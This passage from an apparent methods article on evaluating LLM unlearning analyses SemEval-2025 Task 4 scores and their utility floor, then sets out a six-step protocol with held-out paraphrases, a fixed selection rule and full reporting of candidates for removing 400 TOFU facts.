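The score is 1 when the attack does no better than guessing and 0 when the attack separates the two groups perfectly. Entries for the larger model also had to keep at least 75% of the starting MMLU score, a minimum of 0.371.

The table lists the top five teams for the larger model, plus SHA256, which fell below the floor. The last column shows what each entry would have scored if the organisers had combined the three parts with a harmonic mean.

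| Team | Task | Privacy | MMLU | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |

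The utility floor decided the contest. Without it, SHA256 would have won with 0.711, despite losing almost half of the model's MMLU score.

ZJUKLAB came second with the highest task score of the top five, but its privacy score of 0.048 means the attack could almost perfectly tell forgotten biographies from unseen ones. The team concludes in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that ROUGE and membership inference are not enough to judge unlearning. Dorna and colleagues' version of this ranking uses a harmonic mean, which penalizes poor privacy much more than the contest's scoring did. With a harmonic mean, ZJUKLAB would have ranked below both YNU and Mr. Snuffleupagus.

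The organisers allowed some selection on the private data. Each team could submit up to five programs, and the leaderboard showed only the best result. If all five were equally good, the best score would overstate their true score by about 1.16 standard deviations of the measurement error. A team that submitted one program would not have this advantage. The organisers could have removed this bias by asking each team to name its main entry in advance.

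### A protocol for 400 forget examples

Suppose a developer has to remove 400 question-answer pairs about 20 people, as in TOFU's largest task. The procedure below combines the reserved tests with ordinary precautions against selection bias. The numbers are examples.

The developer first writes down the claim that the final evaluation should support. Here, the claim is that the deployed model does not reveal these 400 facts to people who ask in ordinary language, and that it remains useful on similar topics. The developer does not claim that the model matches a retrained one or that an outsider can't tell whose data was removed. Either claim would need further tests.

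**2. Dividing the wordings.** The developer prepares six versions of each question. The selection group gets the original and two paraphrases. The final group gets two new paraphrases and one indirect question, which describes the person without naming them. Both groups cover all 400 facts because the claim is about all of them. A different person or language model should write the final group, since paraphrases from one source tend to resemble each other.

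Utility questions need a similar split between model selection and final evaluation, but with different facts in each group. The final group should include benign questions close to the forgotten topic. With 400 such questions, the standard error would be at most 2.5 points, half that of WMDP++.

To claim that a method will work on future requests, the developer would also have to set aside whole forget sets, as SemEval did.

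**3. The developer fixes the selection rule, the utility floor and the trial budget.** For example, the developer allows 27 trials, rejects any candidate that keeps less than 90% of the original model's utility, and chooses the remaining candidate that reveals the fewest facts on the selection wordings. If no candidate passes, the run counts as failed. The floor is a judgement about how much damage is acceptable, and published floors vary. SemEval used 75%, and Dorna and colleagues used 80%.

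The selection rule should be numerical as far as possible. In *ShadowBench*, four of the six reported checkpoints are not the ones that the perplexity criteria alone would select. For NPO on Qwen3-8B, the epoch after the reported one had a much higher perplexity on the answers about Musk, 10,475, and was still below the utility limit at 45. Maharjan and Liu also checked the text for signs of collapse, which may explain some of their choices, but readers can't reproduce that judgement from the table.

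4. The developer applies the rule to select one checkpoint, records the choice and makes no more changes to the model. A stress test on a shortlist belongs in this step if step 3 included one.

**5. The developer runs the reserved tests once.** The developer scores the final wordings with a new judge, then runs the benign questions and the stress tests that selection did not use. If the model revealed 8 of the 400 facts (2%) on one selection wording and reveals 24 (6%) on a new one, the leak rate has risen by about three standard errors, so the selection score was too optimistic.

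A perfect result has limits too. If the model reveals none of the facts on one new wording of each question, the highest leak rate $p$ that is consistent with this at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1 - p)^{400} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.75%. This treats the 400 results as independent and applies only to wordings of the same kind.

If the model fails the final evaluation, the developer can go back to tuning, but the wordings used in that evaluation then become selection data. The next evaluation needs new wordings, and the report should mention the first failure.

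**6. Reporting all candidates.** The developer publishes the selection scores of all 27 candidates, including those below the utility floor. Rerunning the chosen settings with, say, five random seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance. The developer must not then replace the chosen checkpoint with the best of the five, because that would be another round of selection.

The report should also give the result under a second selection rule, such as the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. The developer names this rule in step 3 and also runs the reserved tests on the model it selects. If the two rules give similar results, readers can be more confident that the finding does not depend on the rule.

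No study here compares this whole procedure with the usual practice of tuning and reporting on the same scores, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

| Step | Main basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | general practice | the same score can be good for suppression and bad for matching a retrained model |
| Keep back new wordings and indirect questions | evidence | exact text and paraphrases gave different winners in Wang and colleagues' tests; the name persisted in Maharjan and Liu's |
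| Set a utility floor | evidence | it changed the winner in Ramakrishna and colleagues' contest |
| Fix the rule and trial budget in advance | general practice | the best of many noisy scores is partly luck |
| Use a new judge | mostly general practice | a change of answer format altered the comparison of methods in Fan and colleagues' tests |
| Keep back benign questions close to the topic | evidence | Diamant and colleagues found large losses that MMLU missed |
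| Keep back a stress test | evidence | models with similar direct scores differed widely in Diamant and colleagues' worst-case tests |
| Run the reserved tests once | general practice | repeated use turns a test into a selection metric |
| Publish all candidates | general practice | readers can apply other selection rules |
| Repeat with several seeds | evidence | identical settings gave noticeably different losses in Yao's runs |
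| Report a second selection rule | evidence | the winner changed in four of six tasks on re-selection from Wang and colleagues' results |
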